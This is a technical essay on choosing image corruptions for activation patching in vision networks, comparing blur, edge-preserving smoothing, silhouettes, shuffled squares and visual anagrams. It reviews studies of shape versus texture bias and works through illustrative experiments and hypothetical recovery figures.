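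The filter separates strong contrast from weak contrast, which only roughly matches the difference between edges and texture. It keeps the texture of a zebra's stripes but may remove the outline of a brown deer against brown bracken. It also makes surfaces look flat and painted, and can turn gentle shading into steps with false edges between them.

Burgert and colleagues used two measures of how well a filter preserves shape. For the correlation of brightness gradients, the bilateral filter scored 86% and Gaussian blur 58%. For the similarity of edge maps, both scored 74%, so the bilateral filter's advantage came entirely from the first measure. A median filter removed about as much texture as Gaussian blur but kept only 51% of the shape score. The bilateral filter seems the best of the three for studying edges, despite the texture it leaves.

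**Line drawings** change the image the most. An edge detector draws black lines on white wherever brightness changes sharply. This removes colour, shading and most texture but keeps the positions of the contours. Each border becomes a line with two edges, and long grass can become a dense mass of lines. A network trained on photographs will have processed few similar images.

To study edges, the drawing should be the clean image and a copy with some of the lines erased should be the corrupted one. This works only for drawings that the network recognises. If the photograph were the clean image and the drawing the corrupted one, both would contain the contours, so patching would find the blocks that carry everything except the contours.

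### An experiment that crosses blur with smoothing

The following design uses three blur widths and the bilateral filter on a 12-block vision transformer with 24 branches.

1. Choose about 200 photographs that the network classifies correctly, both as they are and after bilateral filtering.
2. Make eight versions of each: the photograph and its smoothed copy, each of them unblurred and blurred with σ = 1, 2 and 4. Smooth first and blur afterwards, because the bilateral filter would treat already blurred edges differently.
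3. Run all eight versions and save the activations. Score them by the logit difference, with the same competitor for all versions of an image.
4. Restore one branch at a time for seven pairs of images: photograph and blurred photograph at each width, smoothed copy and blurred smoothed copy at each width, and photograph and smoothed copy.

This takes 8 ordinary runs and 168 restored runs per image, or 35,200 runs in all. The smoothed copies help separate edges from texture. A smoothed copy and its blurred version differ mostly in strong edges, since both lack much of the texture. The photograph and its smoothed copy differ mostly in texture.

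Suppose that blurring the photograph lowers the score by 3 points, 2 from lost texture and 1 from lost edges. Suppose also that smoothing removes half of the texture's contribution and none of the edges', that one branch carries all the edge information and another all the texture information, and that the effects add up.

| Clean image | Corrupted image | Gap | Recovery, edge branch | Recovery, texture branch |
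|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Blurred photograph | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Smoothed copy | Blurred smoothed copy | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph | Smoothed copy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the blurred photograph alone, the texture branch looks twice as important as the edge branch. The evidence for edges comes from comparing the rows, since the edge branch's recovery fraction rises when both images are smoothed and falls to about zero when only the texture differs. In a real experiment, an edge branch would probably recover a little in the last row, because smoothing also weakens some edges.

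The three widths give a second test. Blurring at σ = 2 already removes hairs that repeat every four pixels, so going to σ = 4 hardly affects them, but it halves the slope of the outline again. The number of points that a texture branch returns should therefore level off after σ = 2, while an edge branch should keep returning more. Points are better than fractions for this comparison because the gap changes with the width. Zebras need a separate analysis because coarser texture, such as stripes that repeat every 16 pixels, is still fading between σ = 2 and σ = 4.

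Late layers have an advantage in any recovery map. Comparing the same branch across rows also removes some of this advantage, because the branch's position doesn't change. A branch that recovers similar shares in all three rows may handle fine detail in general, or it may just be near the output.

One weakness is that the analysis uses only images that the network still classifies correctly after smoothing. These tend to be images it can recognise without much texture, which makes texture branches harder to find. It would help to repeat the analysis on images that the network classifies correctly before smoothing but not after, using only pairs in which the photograph is the clean image.

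The gap in the last row may also be small. On Burgert and colleagues' images, sorted into 16 broad categories, an ordinary vision transformer kept 92% of its accuracy after bilateral filtering and a CLIP transformer kept 95%, compared with 98% for people. A ResNet-50 had classified those images with great confidence, so accuracy probably drops more on ordinary photographs. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept only 62% of its accuracy in the average class, so the full set of classes is the better choice.

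### Which frequencies networks use

A layer can only repair damage to detail that the network uses, so it helps to know which frequencies carry that detail. Subramanian and colleagues tested 14 people and 76 networks on 1,100 images in 16 categories, adding noise at four strengths in each of the seven frequency bands. For each band, they found the noise level that reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the seven thresholds. The curve's width measures how broad a range of frequencies the person or network depends on.

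The width was 1.0 octave for people, and for the networks it ranged from 2.3 octaves in a vision transformer to almost 6 in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors). These widths are rough, because each combination of band and strength had only about 31 images and the strengths doubled at each step. Still, even the narrowest network width was more than twice the human average. In such a network, even a moderate blur probably disturbs several kinds of evidence at once.

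Shao and colleagues estimated frequency reliance by attacking 11 convolutional networks with small adversarial changes and measuring which frequencies those changes contained. They reasoned that an efficient attack would use the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. The attacks had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones, whether or not the network had been trained to match human brain activity. But the brain-matched networks depended less on the top octave, 56 to 112 cycles per image, than the ordinary one did. Frequency reliance therefore depends partly on training, so two networks of the same design could have different recovery maps for the same blur.

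The features a network uses can also change with the image. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred test images for a large CLIP-type transformer without retraining it. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, blurring at σ = 2.5 raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 60% to 96%, the same share as for people. Accuracy on 17 sets of altered images fell only from 78% to 72%.

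The shape figure excludes answers that match neither cue, so it can rise just because texture answers become rarer. Even so, the modest loss of accuracy suggests that the network could already recognise many objects from coarse information and relied on fine detail when it was available. This complicates patching, because the blurred run may depend more on broad form than the clean run did. Restoring a branch's fine detail would then add that detail to a computation that depends on it less.

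### What training on blurred images changes

Yoshihara and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on 40,517 images in four ways: all sharp, all blurred with σ = 4, half sharp and half blurred throughout, or starting at σ = 4 and gradually becoming sharp. They ran each method from eight random starting points. Only the half-and-half mixture produced a network that recognised both sharp images and a wide range of blurred ones. Networks trained only on blurred images worked mainly on images blurred about as much as those used in training, and the gradual schedule was little better than training on sharp images.

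The mixed network handled sharp and blurred images largely through shared features. When Yoshihara and colleagues left one category out of either the blurred or the sharp training images, the network's tolerance carried over to that category from the others. The later layers of such a network probably respond similarly to sharp and blurred images, so patching between the two would have little effect there.

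It is less clear whether such training moves a network from texture to shape. Yoshihara and colleagues found a slight shift. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* reports a much larger one in eight convolutional networks when four fifths of the training images were blurred, at widths up to σ = 8. The units came to prefer lower frequencies, and the middle layers of most networks responded to a broader range. The shift towards shape was small when the blur was weaker and rarer. The amount of blur may account for much of the disagreement, though the networks differed too.

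Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, separated blur from other limits on infant vision. They trained a ResNet-50 on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved on a schedule based on human development from birth to age 25, then tested it on sharp images. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34. Developing sharpness alone raised it to 0.41, developing contrast sensitivity alone to 0.73, and developing all three together to 0.85. The contrast step removes weak frequency components and keeps strong ones, so it resembles edge-preserving smoothing more than blur. Each combination had only one training run, but the 0.32 difference between the contrast and sharpness results is unlikely to be due to chance.

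This result fits the earlier calculation for the deer's coat. Blur weakens outlines and hairs of the same frequency by the same factor, whatever their contrast, so it pushes a network only weakly toward relying on outlines.

### Why a blur width doesn't carry over to another model

A width in pixels means little without the size of the image. For an image N pixels wide and a pattern with F cycles across it,

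share of amplitude remaining = exp(−2π²(σ/N)²F²)

so the effect depends on σ/N. Blur of σ = 2 on a 224-pixel image matches σ = 3 on a 336-pixel image and σ = 4 on a 448-pixel one. Someone who keeps σ = 2 and moves to a model with 448-pixel inputs has halved the blur.

The order of steps matters for the same reason, and resizing before blurring is safer. If a researcher blurs a photograph 1,120 pixels wide with σ = 2 and the model's software then shrinks it to 224 pixels, the blur shrinks to σ = 0.4.

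Shrinking an image also blurs it, since an image 64 pixels wide can't hold more than 32 cycles across its width. When Wolff and colleagues shrank images from 224 to 64 pixels and enlarged them again, the share of shape decisions rose to 91%, almost as high as with Gaussian blur. They think the same step explains why Imagen, an image generator that works at 64 pixels, seemed unusually human-like as a classifier. A model with small inputs may never receive the detail that a blur experiment is meant to remove.

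In a transformer, patch size matters too. A blur with σ = 2 mixes a good deal of the neighbouring patch into pixels within two pixels of a patch's border. Those pixels make up 49% of a 14-pixel patch and 23% of a 32-pixel one, so small patches mix more with their neighbours. Wolff and colleagues found that blur had stronger effects on models with 14-pixel patches than on those with 32-pixel patches, and suggest that small patches encourage a network to use fine texture. The models with 14-pixel patches in that family also tend to be larger, so patch size may not be the only reason.

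Some multimodal models adapt the number of patches to the image, so the same σ/N corresponds to different numbers of patches in different images. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (where "edge" refers to devices such as phones), Erol (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which adapts its patch count, with SmolVLM2-500M, whose image encoder has a fixed resolution. Each lost 3 of 100 right answers under blur. That is too few to reveal a difference, and the models also differed in size and numerical precision.

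Erol's blur was also weaker than its stated σ = 2 implies. The bell curve has no end, so software has to cut it off somewhere. Erol used a 5 by 5 pixel grid, which cuts it off one standard deviation from the center on each side. This reduces the actual spread to about 1.3 pixels and leaves 57% of an 8-pixel wave's amplitude instead of 29%. Yoshihara and colleagues used a grid about 8σ + 1 pixels wide, or 17 pixels for σ = 2, which cuts off almost none of the curve.

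Blur isn't always Gaussian. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists four blurs among ImageNet-C's main corruptions: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. Motion blur, for example, smears detail along one direction and can leave edges parallel to the movement sharp. A recovery map for motion blur could differ from a Gaussian one because of the directions of the edges in the pictures.

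Even σ/N leaves out the size of the object. The same blur removes much more of the detail from a deer that takes up a quarter of the frame's width than from one that fills the frame. Dividing σ by the object's width accounts for this, and plotting recovery against that ratio would show whether a block's apparent role depends on the size of the deer.

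## Silhouettes and altered textures to separate shape from texture

Blur removes fine edges along with fine texture, and edge-preserving smoothing leaves about half of the texture. A silhouette removes everything inside the object's outline and keeps the outline sharp. The 2023 post proposed silhouettes for studying texture and pattern, but they also remove several other things.

### Making a silhouette

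1. Segment the photograph. The result is a mask that assigns each pixel to the object or the background.
2. Fill the object with a single value, usually black.
3. Fill the background with another, usually white.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, used a segmentation network to make the object masks. Any mistake in a mask changes the silhouette's outline. If the mask misses a deer's antlers, the silhouette loses shape as well as texture, so the masks are worth checking by eye.

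Besides texture, the silhouette loses

- the object's colour
- its shading, the gradual changes in brightness that make a body look round
- its inner contours, such as the eye or the near leg where it crosses the belly
- the background.

The contrast at the outline usually changes too. If the coat has an average brightness of 0.3 and the grass 0.7, painting them black and white raises the difference from 0.4 to 1. Filling each region with its average brightness keeps the difference at 0.4.

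The background can strongly affect how a network classifies a photograph. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) cites earlier work in which networks were far better than people at classifying ImageNet photographs with the main object missing. A branch that carries information about grass and trees could therefore close part of the gap between photograph and silhouette, and a researcher might mistake it for one that handles fur.

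The gap may also be too large to be useful, because a corrupted run close to failure causes the same trouble as very strong noise. Chen and colleagues tested silhouettes of photographs that the networks had classified correctly. ResNet-50 got 4% of them right, AlexNet 8% and GoogLeNet 10%, even though any answer within the right broad category counted. On rough black-and-white versions, which keep some inner contours and background, they got 17%, 20% and 43%. The image sets and scoring differed, but these networks probably needed more than an outline.

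### A ladder of images

Intermediate images divide the large gap into smaller ones that are easier to interpret. Each image in the series differs from the one before it in one respect.

| Image | Change from the image above | What patching between the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Photograph | | |
| 2. Object on a plain background | Surroundings removed | Use of the background |
| 3. The same in grey | Object's colour removed | Use of the object's colour |
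| 4. Inner texture replaced | An unrelated texture in place of the object's own | Use of the object's texture |
| 5. Outline filled with the unrelated texture | Inner contours and shading removed | Use of inner form |
| 6. Silhouette | Unrelated texture removed | Response to the unrelated texture |

Image 4 combines the grey object with texture from an unrelated picture, such as gravel. A bilateral filter smooths the object but keeps its shading and strong inner contours. Subtracting a smoothed copy of the gravel picture from the original leaves its fine detail, which is added inside the object. Scaling this detail to the same standard deviation as the detail the filter removed from the object keeps the amount of texture about constant. Image 5 has the same gravel on a flat fill.

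Skipping image 5 and going straight from the replaced texture to the silhouette would remove both the inner contours, which probably lowers the score, and the misleading gravel, which may raise it. The two effects could cancel. With image 5 included, the last pair serves as a control, since neither image contains anything of the deer's interior. If the silhouette scores higher than image 5, the silhouette should be the clean image of that pair.

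Suppose the deer-minus-cat logit difference for the six images is 4.0, 3.4, 3.0, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.2. The gap between photograph and silhouette is 4.2, of which the deer's own texture accounts for 2.2. A branch that restores 0.6 points of the full gap has a recovery fraction of 0.14, but this fraction doesn't show what information the branch carries. If the branch restores all 0.6 points between images 1 and 2 and nothing between images 3 and 4, it carries information about the background.

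The changes in score at each step add up to the full gap between photograph and silhouette, but the points that a branch restores at each step need not add up to what it restores across the full gap. This is because each restoration is made in a different corrupted run. The order of the steps also matters, since colour may contribute little while the fur is visible and much more once the fur is gone. A second ladder that replaces the texture before removing the colour is a useful check. For a 12-block transformer with 24 branches, one ladder takes 6 ordinary and 120 restored runs per image, or 12,600 runs for 100 images.

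Some objects, such as iPods and comic books, are poor candidates for silhouettes because nobody could identify them from their outlines alone. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two have similar rectangular outlines but differ in their inner structure.

### Giving a silhouette a strength

An object is either filled in or it isn't, so silhouettes have no equivalent of a blur width. Blending is the simplest substitute:

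blended image = (1 − β) × clean image + β × corrupted image

Blending the photograph with the silhouette weakens colour, texture, shading, inner contours and background together. Blending images 3 and 4 of the ladder changes only the texture, but lowers its contrast partway through. At β = 0.5, the fur and the gravel each have half their normal contrast, and because they are uncorrelated, their combined contrast is √(0.25 + 0.25), or 71% of normal. Weighting the two textures by √(1 − β) and √β keeps the combined contrast constant.

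Partial replacement swaps the texture completely in a growing share of the object's area, for example a quarter, half and three quarters. Unlike blending, it leaves the remaining fur at full strength. Because texture repeats, a quarter of the coat may be enough for the network, and the score may hardly fall until most of the coat has changed.

How soon it falls probably depends on the design of the network. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, blacked out random squares of ImageNet photographs. With half of each image blacked out, the transformer DeiT-S still classified 70% of the photographs correctly, while a ResNet-50 of similar size classified only 0.1% correctly. Some of the ResNet's errors may come from the edges of the black squares, because its filters slide across them. In a transformer, replacing whole patches avoids mixing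 old and new texture within one token.

### Shuffling patches to keep texture and break shape

Shuffling squares of the image does the opposite, keeping texture and colour but breaking up shape. The size of the squares controls the strength of the corruption. On a 224-pixel image, a 2 by 2 grid gives squares 112 pixels wide, and an 8 by 8 grid gives squares 28 pixels wide.

Shuffling creates seams, which are straight edges where unrelated pieces meet. About 2% of the pixels border a seam in a 2 by 2 grid and 12% in an 8 by 8 grid, so a finer shuffle adds more false edges as well as breaking up smaller parts. One control is to draw thin grey lines along the grid on both the clean and the shuffled image. Another, which Burgert and colleagues also tried, is to rotate each square in place. This breaks contours at the seams but leaves every part of the animal roughly where it was. With a 6 by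 6 grid, 29% of their shape score remained after rotation and 18% after shuffling.

Shuffling the squares of an image is a cleaner test in a vision transformer, because the squares can line up with the patches. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image has 14 patches on each side, so grids of 2 by 2, 7 by 7 and 14 by 14 never cut through a patch, but grids of 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 do. When the squares line up, the shuffled image produces the same patch vectors as the original, in a different order, before the network adds information about position. Attention doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so without that information the network would give the same answer for both images. In a standard vision transformer, the whole gap between results on the original and shuffled images therefore comes from the network's use of position.

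Patching between these two images can match tokens by position or by content. Matching by position puts the clean token from the top left corner, perhaps a piece of antler, over whichever piece is there now. Matching by content gives each piece its own clean activations wherever it has moved. Only matching by content keeps every patch's content in place while restoring what the original arrangement added to it, so it is better suited to finding the blocks that combine parts into a whole. If position information enters only at the start of the network, restoring every token, including the class token, gives a recovery of 1 with either method.

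### What cue conflict and suppression measured

The cat with elephant skin is one of 1,280 cue-conflict images that Geirhos, Michaelis and their colleagues made from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories. They used style transfer, which adjusts an image until its layout resembles one picture and its local statistics resemble another. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose a category. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

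The researchers first tested the networks on silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people did, but they had never trained on such pictures, so unfamiliarity could explain the failures. The researchers then turned to cue-conflict images because these look more like photographs.

Other evidence suggests that networks hardly need outlines to classify ImageNet photographs. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 in which each unit receives input from only a small square of the image. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, its top five predictions included the right class for 70% of ImageNet photographs. The same design trained and tested on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings reached only 10%, compared with 79% for an ordinary ResNet-50. In the cue-conflict test, the ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs chose shape 81% of the time.

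Burgert and colleagues suppressed global shape by shuffling the cells of a 3 by 3 grid, local shape by shuffling those of a 6 by 6 grid, and texture by applying a bilateral filter. Twenty people did the same task as the networks. The table shows what share of their accuracy on the original images the people and the networks kept.

| | Global shape broken up | Local shape broken up | Texture smoothed |
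|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. When they removed two cues at a time, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture and close to zero with only colour. But the result depends on training. The two ResNet-50s have the same design, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy when texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that modern training often covers parts of images with squares, which may prepare a network for shuffling in particular. A 6 by 6 grid also has ten seam lines where a 3 by 3 grid has four, so seams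 may account for some of the losses under local shuffling.

Burgert and colleagues also criticize how people gave their answers in the earlier study. The buttons showed icons of each object's outline, which may have encouraged people to choose by shape, so they used written names instead. This objection applies to the comparison with people but not to the networks' results.

### Why the two tests can disagree

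Suppose a network needs 1.5 points of evidence to identify an object, and texture contributes 3 points and shape 2. When the two cues point to different objects, the network always chooses the one that matches the texture. If a researcher removes either cue, the other is still enough to identify the object. A cue-conflict test would therefore show a total bias towards texture, while a suppression test would show that the network can do without it. Both results would be correct, because the first test measures which cue the network follows when they conflict and the second measures whether it needs a particular cue.

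The two studies also mean different things by texture. For man-made objects, many of the texture images show repeated copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. Each bottle has a complete contour, so a network that recognises bottles by their local shape would be scored as choosing texture.

A shape share can leave out many of a network's answers. Hermann and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 chose the shape for 11.7% of cue-conflict images and the texture for 48.4%, which gives a shape share of 19.5% and ignores the remaining 40% of the images. When they trained the network for longer, with distorted colours, blur, noise and less severe cropping, the shape share rose to 62.2% because shape answers increased to 38.3% and texture answers fell to 23.3%. A network can also have a high share while rarely recognising either cue. Kim and colleagues point out that 8% shape and 2% texture answers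 give the same share as 80% and 20%.

The list of permitted answers may matter even more. Kim and colleagues report that when convolutional networks trained on ImageNet could give any answer, they identified the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When the test allowed only a preselected set of answers, they identified the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape share would be 16% with any answer allowed and 40% with the preselected set.

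Kim and colleagues also found that, across classes, accuracy on the "shape" in cue-conflict images correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. The cue-conflict test therefore seems to measure mostly the use of contours, many of them inside the object. As an alternative, they built a set of 6,000 images with separate pictures for each cue, on which the same kind of network averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture. The shape pictures show objects such as clocks and hourglasses, and the texture pictures show things such as strawberries and brain coral. This makes both cues easy to recognise, but the set can't be used to tell which cue a network uses for something that has both, such as a deer.

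The two original papers agree more than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified only 4% of silhouettes correctly but 58% of shuffled photographs, averaged over grids of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 8 by 8. Burgert and colleagues' basic ResNet-50 did well with squares of about 75 pixels and badly with squares of about 37. Much of the evidence it used was probably the size of an ear or a muzzle, larger than a few hairs but smaller than the whole animal. Both sides' results suggest these older networks made little use of the complete outline. "Local shape" seems a more accurate name for the pieces than "texture", though the seams between squares leave some doubt.

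### Shape and texture by layer and unit

Cue-conflict and suppression tests score only a network's final answer, so they can't show whether it used texture in its second layer or its tenth.

Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes to read the shape or texture of cue-conflict images from the activations of AlexNet and ResNet-50. Guessing would score 6.25%. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes read shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%, although AlexNet mostly answers by texture. At the end of ResNet-50's convolutions, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape then became harder to read through AlexNet's final layers and after ResNet-50 averaged each channel over all positions in the image. Such averaging would make an arrangement of parts harder to read in any network. The probes show where shape is readable, but not which layers use it.

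Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated what share of the units in each of ResNet-50's five stages (groups of layers) represents shape and what share represents texture. They used pairs of images with the same shape (one photograph in two different textures) and pairs with the same texture (photographs of different kinds of object). For each kind of pair, they correlated each unit's responses to the two images, added up the correlations across the stage, and converted the totals into shares of its units.

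| Stage | Shape, ordinary training | Texture, ordinary training | Shape, stylised training | Texture, stylised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that the last layers encode most of the shape information. With ordinary training, the share of shape units rises only from 12.5% to 17.0% across the stages, but their estimated number rises from about 157 in the fourth stage to 349 in the fifth, mostly because the total number of units doubles from 1,024 to 2,048. Training on stylised images, which makes texture useless for the task, had a clearer effect. It left the first three stages almost unchanged and altered mainly the last.

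The method has two weaknesses. The formula makes shape, texture and everything else add up to 100%, so texture's share can fall just because shape's rises. Islam and colleagues define shape as the silhouette, but two stylised copies of a photograph also share its inner contours and background layout. Like the probes, the estimates describe what a layer contains.

To test directly how the network uses individual channels, Chen and colleagues set one channel at a time to zero and counted how many cue-conflict images the network stopped classifying correctly by shape and how many by texture. One channel in AlexNet's fourth layer responds to circular patterns, including wheels and clocks. Removing it changed 18 shape answers and 22 texture answers, so it evidently contributed to both.

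When AlexNet channels that an automatic method had labelled as texture detectors were removed one at a time, the network lost almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers on average, which Chen and colleagues describe as a strong texture bias. But the intact network gave about 2.8 times as many texture answers as shape answers, so it had more texture answers to lose. Removing one of these channels seems to have eliminated a slightly larger proportion of the shape answers than of the texture answers.

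The same correction applies to a version of AlexNet trained to resist adversarial attacks. Removing its texture channels eliminated about as many shape answers as texture answers, and Chen and colleagues call these channels generalists. This network chose shape about 65% of the time, so the share of texture answers eliminated was nearly twice the share of shape answers. The experiment locates effects in particular channels, but the raw counts don't show whether a channel specialises in shape or texture.

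### Visual anagrams and the range of attention

Shuffling tests usually compare an intact image with a jumbled one. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A network scores on a pair only if it recognises both objects, so guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1.2% of the time.

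Scores varied widely among 86 networks, even those with similar accuracy on photographs. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, and one trained on images with captions scored 77.8%. Training on stylised images raised the shape share in the cue-conflict test but had little or no effect on this score, which suggests that the shape share rose largely because the networks relied less on texture. The published scores are all multiples of 1/72, so they probably rest on 72 pairs, and differences of a few points mean little.

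A network might pass this test by recognising small patterns where two pieces meet. BagNets, whose units can detect these joins but nothing further away, scored 1.4% to 5.5%, although they classified 41% to 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The joins are evidently not enough for networks like BagNets to pass.

To find where a network combines the parts, Doshi and colleagues changed one attention block at a time in DINOv2, which scored 61.1%. They let each patch receive information either only from patches within one or two steps of it or only from patches further away. The class token kept its full range in both conditions. Restricting patches to their neighbours lowered the score sharply in the middle blocks and much less in the early and late blocks. Blocking information from neighbours made little or no difference at any depth.

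This experiment intervenes on particular blocks, so it is better evidence about location than the probes are. It indicates that the middle blocks' long-range attention contributed to recognising the arrangement. But the two conditions cut off very different numbers of patches. DINOv2 divides the image into 256 patches, and at most 13 lie within two steps of any one patch. Restricting attention to neighbours therefore cuts off at least 243 patches, while removing the neighbours cuts off at most 13. A fairer comparison would let each patch attend to 13 distant patches chosen at random.

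Comparing the same restriction across depths avoids this problem, so the dip in the middle blocks is the more convincing result. It could still reflect a general sensitivity of those blocks, since the class token also changed most there. The evidence that the dip is about shape would be stronger if the same restriction had little effect on objects that the network can recognise from texture. A supervised transformer showed a smaller effect, but it started at 23.6% and had less room to fall.

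Doshi and colleagues also compared the activations for pairs of images, layer by layer. In a large transformer trained first to match CLIP's image encoder and then on captions, images made of the same pieces had the most similar activations in the early layers. Just past the midpoint, the activations for images of the same kind of object became more alike, and by the end of the network, sharing pieces made no difference. This shift did not occur in ResNet-50. The comparison shows where in the network the activations start to reflect how the pieces are arranged, but not whether the model's answer depends on that arrangement.

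Anagrams would make unusually good pairs for activation patching, because both images show a recognisable object and contain almost the same pixels. For a wolf and elephant pair, the score could be the wolf logit minus the elephant logit. The pictures are 256 pixels wide, and cropping them to 224 pixels, as Doshi and colleagues did, trims the 12 outer pieces, which differ between the two arrangements. Resizing the whole picture instead keeps the pieces matched.

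### Figure and ground with random textures

A network has to separate a deer from the grass before it can use the deer's outline. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether 25 vision transformers separate the two by shape or by texture. The researchers trained a linear probe on every layer to label each patch of ordinary photographs as figure (the object) or ground (everything else). They then applied the same probes, without further training, to versions of the photographs in which random textures or flat colours filled the two regions. These versions resemble image 5 of the ladder, but with the background textured as well.

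The probes lost no accuracy for several networks, which suggests that they did not rely on textures such as fur and grass there. For most of the networks trained to name objects, the probes lost a good deal of accuracy but still did better than a guess based on where objects usually appear in photographs. Further tests with artificial regions showed a strong preference for treating surrounded regions as figure, a clear preference for convex regions, weaker evidence of a preference for stripes with parallel sides, and no clear evidence of one for symmetric regions.

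Changing the textures in an image is a useful test because it can reveal when a probe relies on texture. Probes on early layers did better than chance on ordinary photographs but fell to about chance when the textures changed, so they had probably learned which textures tend to belong to objects. Among the probes that still worked after the change, those on the middle layers did best. In some networks, the bias towards convex and parallel-sided regions was stronger in later layers than in the layers that did best on photographs.

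According to the study, its probes can't show how figure-ground information affects recognition. Activation patching could test this, because each probe's weights define a direction in the activations. A researcher could run the network on a photograph and its shuffled copy, match the tokens by content, and restore the photograph's values along only that direction, one block at a time. If this recovered the object's name more than restoring random directions did, with the changes scaled to equal size, the network would be using the figure-ground information as well as containing it.

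## How the choice of corruption limits the conclusion

Patching misses any branch whose output is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, even if the network depends on it heavily. So a branch that detects the deer's outline will score about 0 when the corruption consists of greying the image.

If the corruption removes two cues, the restoration brings back the effects of both. Suppose a branch in the clean run adds 2 points to the deer-minus-cat score because the coat is brown and 1 point because it is hairy. A silhouette removes both cues, and restoring the branch returns 3 points. It would also return 3 points if the brown color added 1 point and the hair added 2. Testing more images would give a more precise estimate of the total but would not show how much each cue contributed.

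Restoring a branch can even recover points that the branch never contributed. If noise makes a branch respond as it normally does to gravel, this might lower the deer score by 1 point. Restoring the branch would then recover that point, although the branch added nothing to the deer score on the intact photograph.

A recovery map therefore describes the difference between two inputs, including anything the corruption added. The table lists those differences for a typical photograph.

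| Corruption | Removes or weakens | Keeps | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greying | Colour; edges between colours of equal brightness | Other edges, texture, shape | Nothing visible, but grey photographs are rarer in training |
| Recolouring at equal brightness | The object's usual colour | Brightness edges, texture, shape | A misleading colour |
| Pixel noise | Fine detail, then coarser structure as it gets stronger | Broad forms | Speckle and false edges |
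| Gaussian blur | Sharp edges, fine texture | Colour, broad forms | Soft ramps in place of edges |
| High-pass filtering | Broad forms, large areas of colour | Fine edges, fine texture | Light and dark bands along edges |
| Bilateral filtering | Low-contrast texture, faint outlines | Strong edges, colour, most shading | Flat surfaces, false steps |
| Replaced texture | The object's own texture | Outline, shading, strong inner contours | An unrelated texture |
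| Silhouette | Texture, colour, shading, inner contours, background | Outline | Usually a stronger contrast at the outline |
| Shuffled squares | Outline, arrangement of parts | Colour, texture, parts smaller than a square | Seams |

Most of these corruptions change several image properties at once, but no two change the same set, so comparing their maps can narrow down what information a branch carries.

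### Comparing two branches under two corruptions

Suppose a researcher makes two corrupted versions of some photographs, one by blurring them and the other by blending the originals with their silhouettes, and adjusts the strength of each corruption until it lowers the deer-minus-cat score by 4 points. The recovery fractions below, for restoring an early branch and a late branch, are invented.

| | Blur | Silhouette | Blur minus silhouette |
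|---|---|---|---|
| Early branch | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Late branch | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.30 |

The interaction is the difference between the two differences:

interaction = (0.40 − 0.10) − (0.15 − 0.45) = 0.60

Suppose instead that a late branch has a recovery of 0.45 under both corruptions and an early branch has a recovery of 0.15 under both. The late branch leads by 0.30 each time, so the interaction is (0.15 − 0.15) − (0.45 − 0.45) = 0. A silhouette map alone would make this late branch look almost as specialized for silhouettes as the one in the table, but the zero interaction shows that its lead is not specific to silhouettes.

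Blur and silhouettes both remove fine texture, but only blur softens the outline. The early branch recovers much more under blur, so it probably carries the sharpness of the outline. If it mainly carried fine texture such as hairs, it should have done well under both corruptions. The late branch carries something that a silhouette removes and blur mostly spares, which could be colour, shading, large inner contours, coarse texture or the background. "Shape branch" would be a poor name for it, since a silhouette keeps the animal's outline. Converting the images to grey would test whether the late branch carries colour, and cutting out the background would test whether it carries background information.

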